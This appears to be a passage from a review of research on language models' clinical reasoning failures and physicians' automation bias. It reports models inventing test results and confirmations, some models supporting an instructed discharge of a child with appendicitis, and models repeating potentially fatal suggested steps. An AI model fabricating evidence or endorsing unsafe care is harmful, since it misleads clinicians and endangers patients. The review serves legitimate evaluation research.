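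A 78-year-old man with leukaemia arrived with a fever, a cough and septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure caused by infection. Kimi K2 Thinking diagnosed pneumonia with septic shock without requesting any results. Its plan included a blood count, which would have revealed the leukaemia, but it had already made its diagnosis. It proposed appropriate treatment for the infection. A reader could find the failure only by noticing that no blood result supported the diagnosis, which is easier to see in a log of requests than in the reasoning.

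Sometimes the gap is visible in the text. In a lymphoma case, GPT-OSS-20B wrote that it needed a test for certain gene rearrangements, which call for stronger chemotherapy. The patient had them, but the model then assumed otherwise and chose the standard treatment.

Judging the reasoning by its quality would have missed most of the failures. Claude Opus 4.6 graded 1,008 pieces of reasoning from 17 of the models, and 91% met the threshold for high-quality clinical reasoning. Yet across all 32 models, fewer than half of the diagnoses in every round were fully correct.

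Poor judgement may not explain the whole drop in requests. Only 59% of requests returned any information, and according to the published notes, "benchmark interface issues" kept one model from obtaining bone marrow results. A summary of Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning also shows that it took the final-round instructions to mean it could no longer request anything. Repeating the final round with an explicit reminder that requests were still allowed would show how much this misreading contributed to the drop.

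### Evidence the model had and did not use

*Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026) describes a patient with organizing pneumonia, a lung inflammation linked in this case to smoking. Early scans and cell samples suggested cancer. The lesion later shrank and biopsy results arrived, but the model overlooked both and diagnosed a type of lung cancer.

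*A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models on Expert-Authored Clinical Reasoning* (Ismail, Chen and Merali, 2026) reports a similar error in the case of a patient admitted with heart failure. The patient's level of BNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, had fallen from 1,240 to 680, which was evidence against continuing fluid overload. GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all failed to use this trend and kept to the admission diagnosis.

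A reader could not detect either failure from the reasoning alone, because the early findings were real and supported the diagnosis. The reader would have to check the later entries in the record and ask why the explanation did not mention them. Errors are easier to detect when the model mentions a finding but misuses it, as with the negated findings described earlier.

Braitsch and colleagues attribute much of this kind of failure to anchoring, or sticking to a first impression despite later evidence. Of 323 first-round diagnoses that were not fully correct, 212 (66%) were still not fully correct in the third round. They write that wrong diagnoses persisted at nearly twice the rate of correct ones, but 49% of the correct ones also persisted, so the ratio is about 1.3.

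The standard also became stricter from round to round. In one case, "myelodysplastic syndrome", a bone marrow disorder, earned full credit in the first round, but the third round required relapsed leukaemia with a particular chromosome pattern and risk class. Of the 29 models that were right in the first round, 26 lost full credit. Some of them had correctly updated the diagnosis to leukaemia and left out only the finer details, which is a different failure from ignoring the new evidence.

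### Invented evidence

In another leukaemia case, a summary of Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning described a mutation in the gene FLT3 as confirmed. The model had received no such result, and the patient's mutation was in a different gene, TP53. The model then recommended gilteritinib, a drug that targets FLT3.

The FLT3 mutation would look like any other finding to someone without the record, but a simple text search of the record would show that it was invented. Invented image findings take more work to catch because someone has to look at the scan. *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning* includes a patient with a cavernoma, a cluster of abnormal blood vessels in the brain. The model described cysts and the head of a tapeworm, neither of which was on the scan, and diagnosed a parasitic infection.

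Invented findings were rare in the reasoning that Braitsch and colleagues examined. Similarly, the transcription in Cedar's citations was nearly perfect, and false statements were a small minority of the errors in the DeepRare review.

### Alternatives dropped too early

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each case went from a differential diagnosis through tests to a final diagnosis and treatment. The models did best on the final diagnosis and worst on the differential, where the failure rate often exceeded 80%. In 2023, *Assessing the Utility of ChatGPT Throughout the Entire Clinical Workflow* also found that ChatGPT did best on the final diagnosis, with 76.9% correct, and worst on the initial differential.

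Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle on one answer while they should still be considering several. But they inferred this premature closure from the scores and did not look for it in the reasoning. A model failed a question unless it chose every correct option and no incorrect one, which is harder when a question has many correct options. A model that judges each option correctly 85% of the time would fail about 80% of questions with ten options (1 − 0.85^10). A model that listed one disease too many would also fail, although that is the opposite of premature closure.

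In the study's regression on accuracy, the gap between differentials and final diagnoses is about 21 percentage points, which is still large but much smaller than the failure rates suggest. The researchers also left optional reasoning settings off, so the newer models may do better in normal use.

Reasoning text provides more direct evidence. In one case from Braitsch and colleagues, a 70-year-old man with a dark lump on his ankle had relapsed lymphoma. Claude Opus 4.6 first suggested Kaposi sarcoma, a cancer that often appears on the skin of people with weakened immunity. It then wrote that the colour was wrong for Kaposi sarcoma and listed lymphoma as a possibility, but chose Kaposi sarcoma anyway. A careful reader could catch this inconsistency from the full reasoning alone, but probably not from a short final answer.

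In *CLExEval*, Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases systematically. They took 40 rare cases and prepared five versions of each, with progressively less information. Two small models, GPT-4o-mini and the medical model HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, diagnosed every version. Two physicians and two senior medical interns then gave 5,600 scores for qualities such as diagnostic precision and use of evidence.

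The first and last rows of this table are published figures. The middle three are calculated from the published numbers and percentages of failures.

| Version of the case | GPT-4o-mini correct | HuatuoGPT correct |
|---|---|---|
| Full text, including the name of the disease | 95% | 78% |
| Name removed | 65% | 60% |
| Strongest clue also removed | 63% | 48% |
| Two strongest clues removed | 30% | 43% |
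| Most major clues removed or made vague | 33% | 23% |

Ajmal M. and colleagues present GPT-4o-mini's fall from 95% to 32.5% as sensitivity to missing information. Nearly half of the fall came from removing the name of the disease while leaving all the clinical evidence in place. The 95% is therefore weak evidence that the model can diagnose, since it could copy the answer. Some of the remaining fall is reasonable because a physician would also struggle without the main clues, though the study did not test physicians on the reduced cases.

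A program searched the reasoning behind each wrong answer for the correct disease and found it in 68.6% of GPT-4o-mini's 86 failures and 44% of HuatuoGPT's 100. The researchers call this a mismatch between reasoning and output. But the prompt called for three to five possible diagnoses, so in many of these cases the model may have listed the right disease and chosen another. A reader could see the right disease on the list, but would need medical knowledge to see that the model was wrong to reject it.

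Automated judges missed errors that human experts caught. In one case, HuatuoGPT's reasoning contained clues to pyloric atresia, a blockage at the outlet of the stomach, but it diagnosed a blockage further along, in the duodenum. Automated judges had the correct answer but still gave the diagnosis full marks, while the human experts gave it zero. As a judge, GPT-4o-mini approved only 15.5% of wrong diagnoses but 97.0% of the responses that the experts had marked down for considering alternatives poorly.

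### Critical points left out

On the five weighted checklists described earlier, the three models met 32.4% to 41.7% of the criteria that Ismail and colleagues rated critical (5 on a scale from 1 to 5). All three models missed the same 55 of those 108 criteria.

One scenario describes a patient who seems to have pneumonia or sepsis but has been poisoned by salicylate, the active substance in aspirin. The patient was taking an anti-inflammatory painkiller, a diuretic and a blood pressure drug, a combination that can damage the kidneys. Damaged kidneys clear salicylate more slowly, which makes the poisoning worse, but no model made this connection.

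Omissions like this are the hardest failures to find by checking an explanation, because every sentence in the explanation can be true and well sourced. Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia in the 81-year-old woman and cites her crackles, her breathing rate, the X-ray and a suitable guideline, but never mentions her new sleeping pill, which might be adding to her confusion. A reviewer who checked each claim would find nothing wrong, and her physician might let her keep taking the pill. To notice the omission, the reviewer would need a list of what a good answer should contain, or would have to work through the case independently.

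Language models are unreliable at finding omissions without a list of what the answer should contain. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) examined cases in which clinicians judged a medical chatbot's answer incomplete but a model judged it complete. In 49% to 77% of these cases, the judging model's explanation gave no sign that the model had detected the missing point.

Omissions also seem to be more common than false statements. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) found more omissions than false statements in 29 of 30 models. In the treatment phase, the models made a wrong decision on 3.2% of the criteria for decisions and left out a required one on 19.3%. Jiang and colleagues cite a similar result from GAMUT, a general test of long answers that is only about 1% medical. Omissions caused about two-thirds of failures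 in the weakest models on that test and over a quarter in the strongest.

Jiang and colleagues also treat the results from Ismail and colleagues as clinical confirmation that omissions are the main type of error. The results are weaker evidence for this, because a model could fail a criterion by leaving something out or by getting it wrong. In the scenario about a pregnant woman with asthma and dangerously high blood pressure, the clinicians wanted the models to weigh the benefits of the drug labetalol against the risk to her breathing. The models mentioned the risk but overstated it, describing the drug as simply ruled out.

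The claim that models do worst on the most important criteria is also weakly supported. Their high scores on trivial criteria come from only ten items. On criteria of weight 3 or 4, the models scored between 24% and 46%, much the same as on the critical ones. The pregnancy scenario alone accounts for 33 of the 55 critical criteria that no model met. In the other four scenarios, every model missed the same 22 of 70 critical criteria (31%). Ismail and colleagues also kept only scenarios on which the models averaged below 60%, so these rates do not measure how often models miss critical points in ordinary cases.

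### How far the classifications can be compared

Researchers use the same terms for different failures. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, removed the correct option from multiple-choice questions and counted any answer as premature closure. On MedQA, five models answered 55% to 81% of these questions, although they could have declined. An instruction to abstain when uncertain lowered the average from about 70% to 48%.

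Handler and colleagues also tested prompts designed to provoke unsafe advice. One described a five-year-old with clear signs of appendicitis and told the model to write notes sending the child home. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 supported the discharge, sometimes while naming appendicitis as the leading diagnosis. The researchers counted this as premature closure even when the model had identified the right disease.

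| Study | What counted as premature closure | How the researchers identified it |
|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | Settling on one disease too soon | Inferred from low scores on differentials and high scores on final diagnoses |
| Handler and colleagues | Answering when the safer response was to abstain, ask, refer or refuse | Counted answers to altered questions and had models judge free-text replies |
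| Braitsch and colleagues | Accepting a diagnosis before checking it adequately | Had Claude Opus 4.6 label the reasoning |
| *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning* | Committing early and not revising after new information | Analysed failed cases |

Labels can be inconsistent even within one study. In the case of the man with the lump on his ankle, three models chose Kaposi sarcoma in the first round. The labelling model called this anchoring in Claude Sonnet 4.6, premature closure in Claude Opus 4.6 and availability bias (giving too much weight to a diagnosis that comes easily to mind) in Kimi K2 Thinking. The labelling model was itself Claude Opus 4.6, and an author checked only 50 of its 1,008 evaluations.

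A team's error categories also determine what it can find. Braitsch and colleagues did not count incomplete work-ups, missed findings or wrong diagnoses as reasoning errors, because other parts of the benchmark measured them. Their figure of 93 errors in 1,008 evaluations is therefore not an overall failure rate. *ClinicalMC* (2026) sorted 200 errors into five types, one of which was ordering too many tests and treatments. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) describes a model that failed to act on abnormal laboratory results and ended the consultation without a diagnosis. A team that looked only for hasty conclusions would miss these problems.

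Comparisons with people need the same caution. Braitsch and colleagues write that the models fail like novice clinicians, but they did not test any novices. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that labeling errors by both clinicians and models as anchoring, for example, does not show that the two fail on the same cases. A hospital that wanted physicians to catch a model's errors would have to test both on the same patients.

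It is safer to compare models within one study, or to compare rates of a narrowly defined event, such as citing a result that is not in the record. The finding that omissions outnumber false statements is also fairly robust, because it comes from studies that categorized errors differently.

### Which failures newer models have reduced

Newer models scored higher in the study by Braitsch and colleagues, and some were much better at correcting a wrong first diagnosis. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its incomplete or wrong first-round diagnoses by the third round, and Claude Opus 4.6 corrected seven of eight. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came out later, corrected none of nine. No model averaged more than 3.4 requests in the final round, so even the better models still stopped searching too early.

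Rao and colleagues found that newer models scored higher overall but were still weakest at differentials. Handler and colleagues found mixed results. GPT-5.4 closed prematurely on 21% of ordinary health questions, compared with 45% for the older DeepSeek R1. But Claude Opus 4.7 chose an answer to 81% of the MedQA questions that had no correct option, compared with 55% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

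Ismail and colleagues did not test older models, so their results cannot show whether critical omissions have become rarer. None of the four main studies tested the strongest models of late 2026.

Some newer models also give researchers less reasoning to read. Ajmal M. and colleagues tried GPT-5.1-chat in a pilot but dropped it because it refused to write out its reasoning step by step. Braitsch and colleagues could obtain full reasoning from only 17 of their 32 models. For the others, a reader would have to look for errors in a summary or the final answer.

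## Whether seeing the reasoning helps physicians catch errors

A good explanation or full log protects a patient from a wrong diagnosis only if a reader notices the error. Physicians sometimes accept a computer's advice without enough scrutiny, a tendency known as automation bias. Written reasons could reduce this bias by giving physicians something to check, or increase it by making a wrong answer more convincing. To find out which, researchers must show physicians the same advice with and without reasons, and analyze the cases with wrong advice separately.

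Before language models were common, researchers tested this by showing clinicians marked images. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a 2023 study in which Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 clinicians in 13 US states to assess patients with acute respiratory failure. When the clinicians saw systematically biased predictions from an AI program, their accuracy fell 11.3 percentage points below their unaided level. Showing them which areas of the chest X-ray the program had used restored little of the lost accuracy. Marked areas don't show how the program interpreted them, so a written explanation might work better.

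### Radiologists and three forms of advice

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested written explanations with 101 US radiologists, who had an average of nearly 14 years' experience. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 cases from a *New England Journal of Medicine* picture quiz, for 2,020 assessments in total. Each case had a few sentences of text and at least one CT or MRI scan, and the radiologists typed their own answers instead of choosing from options.

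The researchers randomly assigned each radiologist to work without AI or with one of three forms of advice from GPT-4. The table below contains ranges because the researchers reported separate figures for sound and faulty explanations.

| Advice from GPT-4 | GPT-4's diagnosis was right | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed it when it was right | Followed it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
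| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with a chain of thought | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

Only the gain from the chain of thought was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct a model's errors. The figures support this only when the chain of thought is compared with a list of five diagnoses. Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with the chain of thought as with a diagnosis that had little or no explanation.

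At least 5 points of the chain of thought's 7-point advantage over the bare diagnosis came from cases where GPT-4 was right. When asked to reason step by step, GPT-4 solved 16 of the 20 cases instead of 15, and the radiologists accepted its right answers slightly more often. They therefore adopted a right diagnosis from GPT-4 in at least 73% of all assessments (0.80 × 0.908), compared with at most 68% for the bare diagnosis (0.75 × 0.901).

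The ranking of the three forms is also less certain than the benefit over no AI. The chain of thought kept its advantage when the researchers adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right. But it had no significant advantage in cases where all three forms were equally right or equally wrong, and it did not differ significantly from the other two forms when the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' experience and similar traits.

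Errors in the reasoning did not make the radiologists less likely to follow a correct diagnosis. When the chain of thought reached the right diagnosis, they followed it in 94.0% of cases if the explanation contained errors and in 90.8% if it was sound. They may have recognised the right diagnosis without checking the steps.

One patient was a 59-year-old woman with a painful, long-blind eye, a mass behind it and tumours in her liver. She had melanoma of the eye. GPT-4's list of five diagnoses did not include melanoma. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that such a list looks complete and discourages physicians from thinking of anything else. The chain of thought reached melanoma, but one of its steps was headed "Pathological Confirmation" although the case description contained no tissue result. A radiologist who accepted the correct diagnosis could also have accepted this false confirmation.

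The list may not fully explain why radiologists followed its mistakes so often. GPT-4's first choice was wrong in seven cases with the list and in four with the chain of thought, so the radiologists did not face the same errors with both. They rated all three forms about equally helpful, so a hospital that chose between them by asking its physicians would have missed the differences in accuracy. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists.

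### Explanations of skin conditions

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; final version in *Nature Medicine*, August 2026) compared laypeople with physicians. In the study, 623 laypeople judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole, and 153 primary care physicians named up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs of various skin conditions.

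All participants received predictions from an image-recognition program. Some saw only the prediction and the program's confidence, while others also saw a heat map of the important areas, similar pictures, or a written explanation from GPT-4V. GPT-4V received the program's prediction and wrote reasons for it, so its explanation could be plausible but could not report how the program had reached the prediction.

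For laypeople, the program was right about 10 of the 12 photographs. Their accuracy changed as follows:

| Shown with the prediction | When the prediction was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar pictures | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

Written explanations produced the largest gain overall, 7.7 points, because the program was usually right. Compared with the bare prediction, they added 4.8 points when the program was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, written explanations would do more harm than good with a program that was right less than about 58% of the time.

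The explanations rarely mentioned signs that were missing from the picture. More often, they treated an ambiguous feature as clear. In one case, the program mistook an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that the mole's two halves did not match. A layperson looking at the mole would have seen some asymmetry but could not have judged whether it was enough to matter.

Without AI, the physicians named the right condition first in 11.5% of cases. Seeing the AI's prediction alone raised this by 25.8 points, and seeing it with a written explanation raised it by 17.7 points, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant. Wrong predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, regardless of the explanation given. The researchers conclude that experienced physicians resist bad advice.

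That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because physicians who were right 11.5% of the time had few correct answers to lose, whereas the laypeople started at nearly 70%. The researchers also called participants "deferential" if they were wrong every time the program was wrong. A physician who ignored the program and had an 11.5% chance of being right would miss both of two such cases 78% of the time, and would then count as deferential. The same problem affects the comparison with 320 medical students. More of them met this definition, but students know less and so will also make more mistakes of their own.

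Written explanations did help the physicians in one way. The correlation between the physicians' confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without AI. Physicians who know when to be unsure can ask a colleague or order another test, even if the explanation has not led them to the right answer.

### Errors planted in written cases

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., *NEJM AI*, 2026) tested whether training protects physicians from bad advice. The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a model's answers. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

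According to Bihorac, one case described a 55-year-old woman with drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and weakness that worsened during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis. The diagnosis in the altered recommendation was amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. The recommendation cited an electromyogram (a recording of the muscles' electrical activity) that was not in the case. A physician could have caught the error by checking the case description for the test.

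According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, for findings that supported or opposed them, for the final choice and for sensible next steps. Physicians who received accurate recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those who received some flawed ones averaged 73.3%, a difference of 14.0 points after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group's first-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%.

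These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the gap on the cases with errors was about 23 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians may not have seen the errors.

The trial shows that training did not make physicians immune to wrong advice, but not how much the training helped, because everyone took the course. It also had no group that received the wrong diagnoses without the reasons. The invented electromyogram may have made the wrong diagnosis more persuasive, or the physicians may have followed the diagnosis and paid little attention to the reasons.

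In a follow-up, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried a warning instead of more explanation. They gave 72 trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of them flawed. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a numerical rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. Three language models from different families supplied the ratings. The physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

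A warning of this kind shows a busy physician which recommendation to check first. But the researchers had planted the errors, so there was no particular reason to expect the three rating models to share them. When errors are not planted, models from different developers often make the same ones, and a traffic light based on their ratings could then show green for a wrong diagnosis.

### Why the results differ

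Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers compared. Qazi and colleagues compared accurate advice with flawed advice, which measures the harm that wrong advice does. The radiology and skin studies compared advice with and without explanations, and only this comparison can show whether explanations add to that harm.

The radiologists also judge scans as their daily work, so they had knowledge that the laypeople lacked. In an interview for Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu says that experts can test an explanation against their own knowledge, while other people may treat the explanation as part of the evidence. The radiologists rejected about 70% of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses when it explained them step by step.

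Expertise only partly protects physicians against wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which encouraged trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. These radiologists started with high accuracy, so theirs had more room to fall than that of the physicians in the skin study.

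Another difference is how easily a reader can check the explanation against the case. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to an algorithm more often when its output is harder to verify. A physician can search a page of text for an electromyogram in seconds, but needs skill to judge whether a mole's border is irregular. Yet the physicians in Pakistan had short written cases and still did worse with flawed advice. An explanation that is easy to check helps only if the reader checks it, so the reader's skill, time and reason to check seem to matter more than whether the case is an image or a text.

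The kind of error also affects how easily physicians catch it. The electromyogram was an invented finding, which is easier to catch than a finding that an explanation leaves out or weighs wrongly.

None of these trials measured whether an explanation was faithful, and none gave physicians a log like Decision2Care's. The closest evidence is the Cedar study, in which specialists who read accurate citations still repeated most of the system's mistakes.

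### Forming an opinion before seeing the advice

In the skin study, half the participants saw the AI's prediction before making their own diagnosis, and the others saw it afterwards. Among physicians who received written explanations, seeing the prediction first raised the share classed as deferential by 19 percentage points. Xu, Hu and colleagues therefore recommend that physicians make their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. However, final accuracy was about the same either way, and their measure of deference has the weakness described above.

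Other trials also give only limited support to the recommendation that physicians record their own judgement before seeing the AI's. Bihorac describes one in which 70 US physicians worked through written cases. They averaged 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when they gave theirs first, but the difference was not statistically significant. In another trial, 48 physicians listened to recorded heart sounds while an AI grew less reliable, and recording their own judgement first did not improve their overall accuracy.

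A physician who forms an opinion before consulting the AI also has to decide whether to share it with the AI. In an exploratory analysis of 58 exchanges from the trial with 70 physicians, the AI's answer included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had received them and in 3% when it answered first.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, studied how a clinician's input changes a model's diagnoses, using 61 published cases and eight models in 21 configurations. Each model first diagnosed a case alone, then received a clinician's list of diagnoses and suggested next steps, with an instruction to do its own analysis. The model's list shared at least three diagnoses with the clinician's in 65.8% of runs before the model saw the clinician's input and in 93.5% after.

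When the clinician's list contained the right diagnosis, the models included it 20.4 percentage points more often than they did without the list, though some may only have copied it. When the list lacked the right diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 points less often on average, and GPT-4o included it 29.8 points less often. Of the suggested next steps that expert clinicians had rated as potentially fatal, GPT-4o repeated 77.8% and Gemini 3 Pro, at its highest reasoning setting, repeated 11.1%.

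A physician who writes "I think this is pneumonia" and gets back a detailed argument for pneumonia has therefore not obtained an independent second opinion. The physician's message works like the triage nurse's note or the hints in the experiments by Afolabi and colleagues. A physician who wants an independent check could write down a diagnosis without showing it to the model, then compare it with the model's answer.

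### What readers notice and what physicians ask for

Afolabi and colleagues also asked five physicians and ten laypeople to rate the answers that ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave to 30 medical questions posted online. The raters did not know which model had written each answer. The physicians scored accuracy, completeness, logical consistency, urgency and potential for harm, while the laypeople scored trustworthiness, ease of understanding and how easily they could act on the advice.

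The physicians saw clear differences between the models and rated ChatGPT best for accuracy, completeness, urgency and avoiding harm. The laypeople rated all three models about equally well. Laypeople also tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when the physicians considered them more accurate and complete. A patient's trust is therefore a poor guide to the quality of an answer, although the size of the effect is uncertain with so few raters and questions.

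The physicians marked at most 0.7% of any model's answers as containing invented facts. Afolabi and colleagues say the physicians' ratings assess faithfulness, but such ratings measure only plausibility, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued.

Physicians want to see more than a diagnosis. In *Do I Trust the AI?*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 37 physicians score and rank analyses of nine cases, some written by language models and some by other physicians. Each analysis included the questions to ask the patient, the diagnosis and the principles of treatment. The physicians generally thought more highly of models with better benchmark results, but each further improvement on a benchmark raised their opinion less. Xu, Wu and colleagues argue that physicians judge whether the reasoning suits clinical practice and deals with risk, which benchmarks measure poorly.

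Bihorac, who teaches AI in medicine, compares an explanation with a conversation on a ward round. If a trainee suggests amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, Bihorac can ask which finding prompted the idea and what the trainee makes of the drooping eyelids. The second question is especially useful because it concerns evidence the explanation left out. Bihorac would also ask any company selling a diagnostic tool to demonstrate it with the physician and the AI each recording an impression before seeing the other's, and to show what happens when they disagree.

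### What the law requires

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software for health professionals from regulation as a medical device. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify. Among other conditions, exempt software must be intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them. This condition concerns the basis that the software presents, which may not be what produced the recommendation.

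The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. It also requires that the people overseeing a system can interpret its output, override it and remain aware of automation bias. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that a 2026 amendment postponed the deadlines for high-risk systems but left the human oversight duties unchanged. The deadline is now 2 December 2027 for uses the act lists as high-risk, including emergency patient triage, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices. Automatic event records can help a hospital trace what happened, but they do not by themselves allow a reviewer to re-run the diagnosis.
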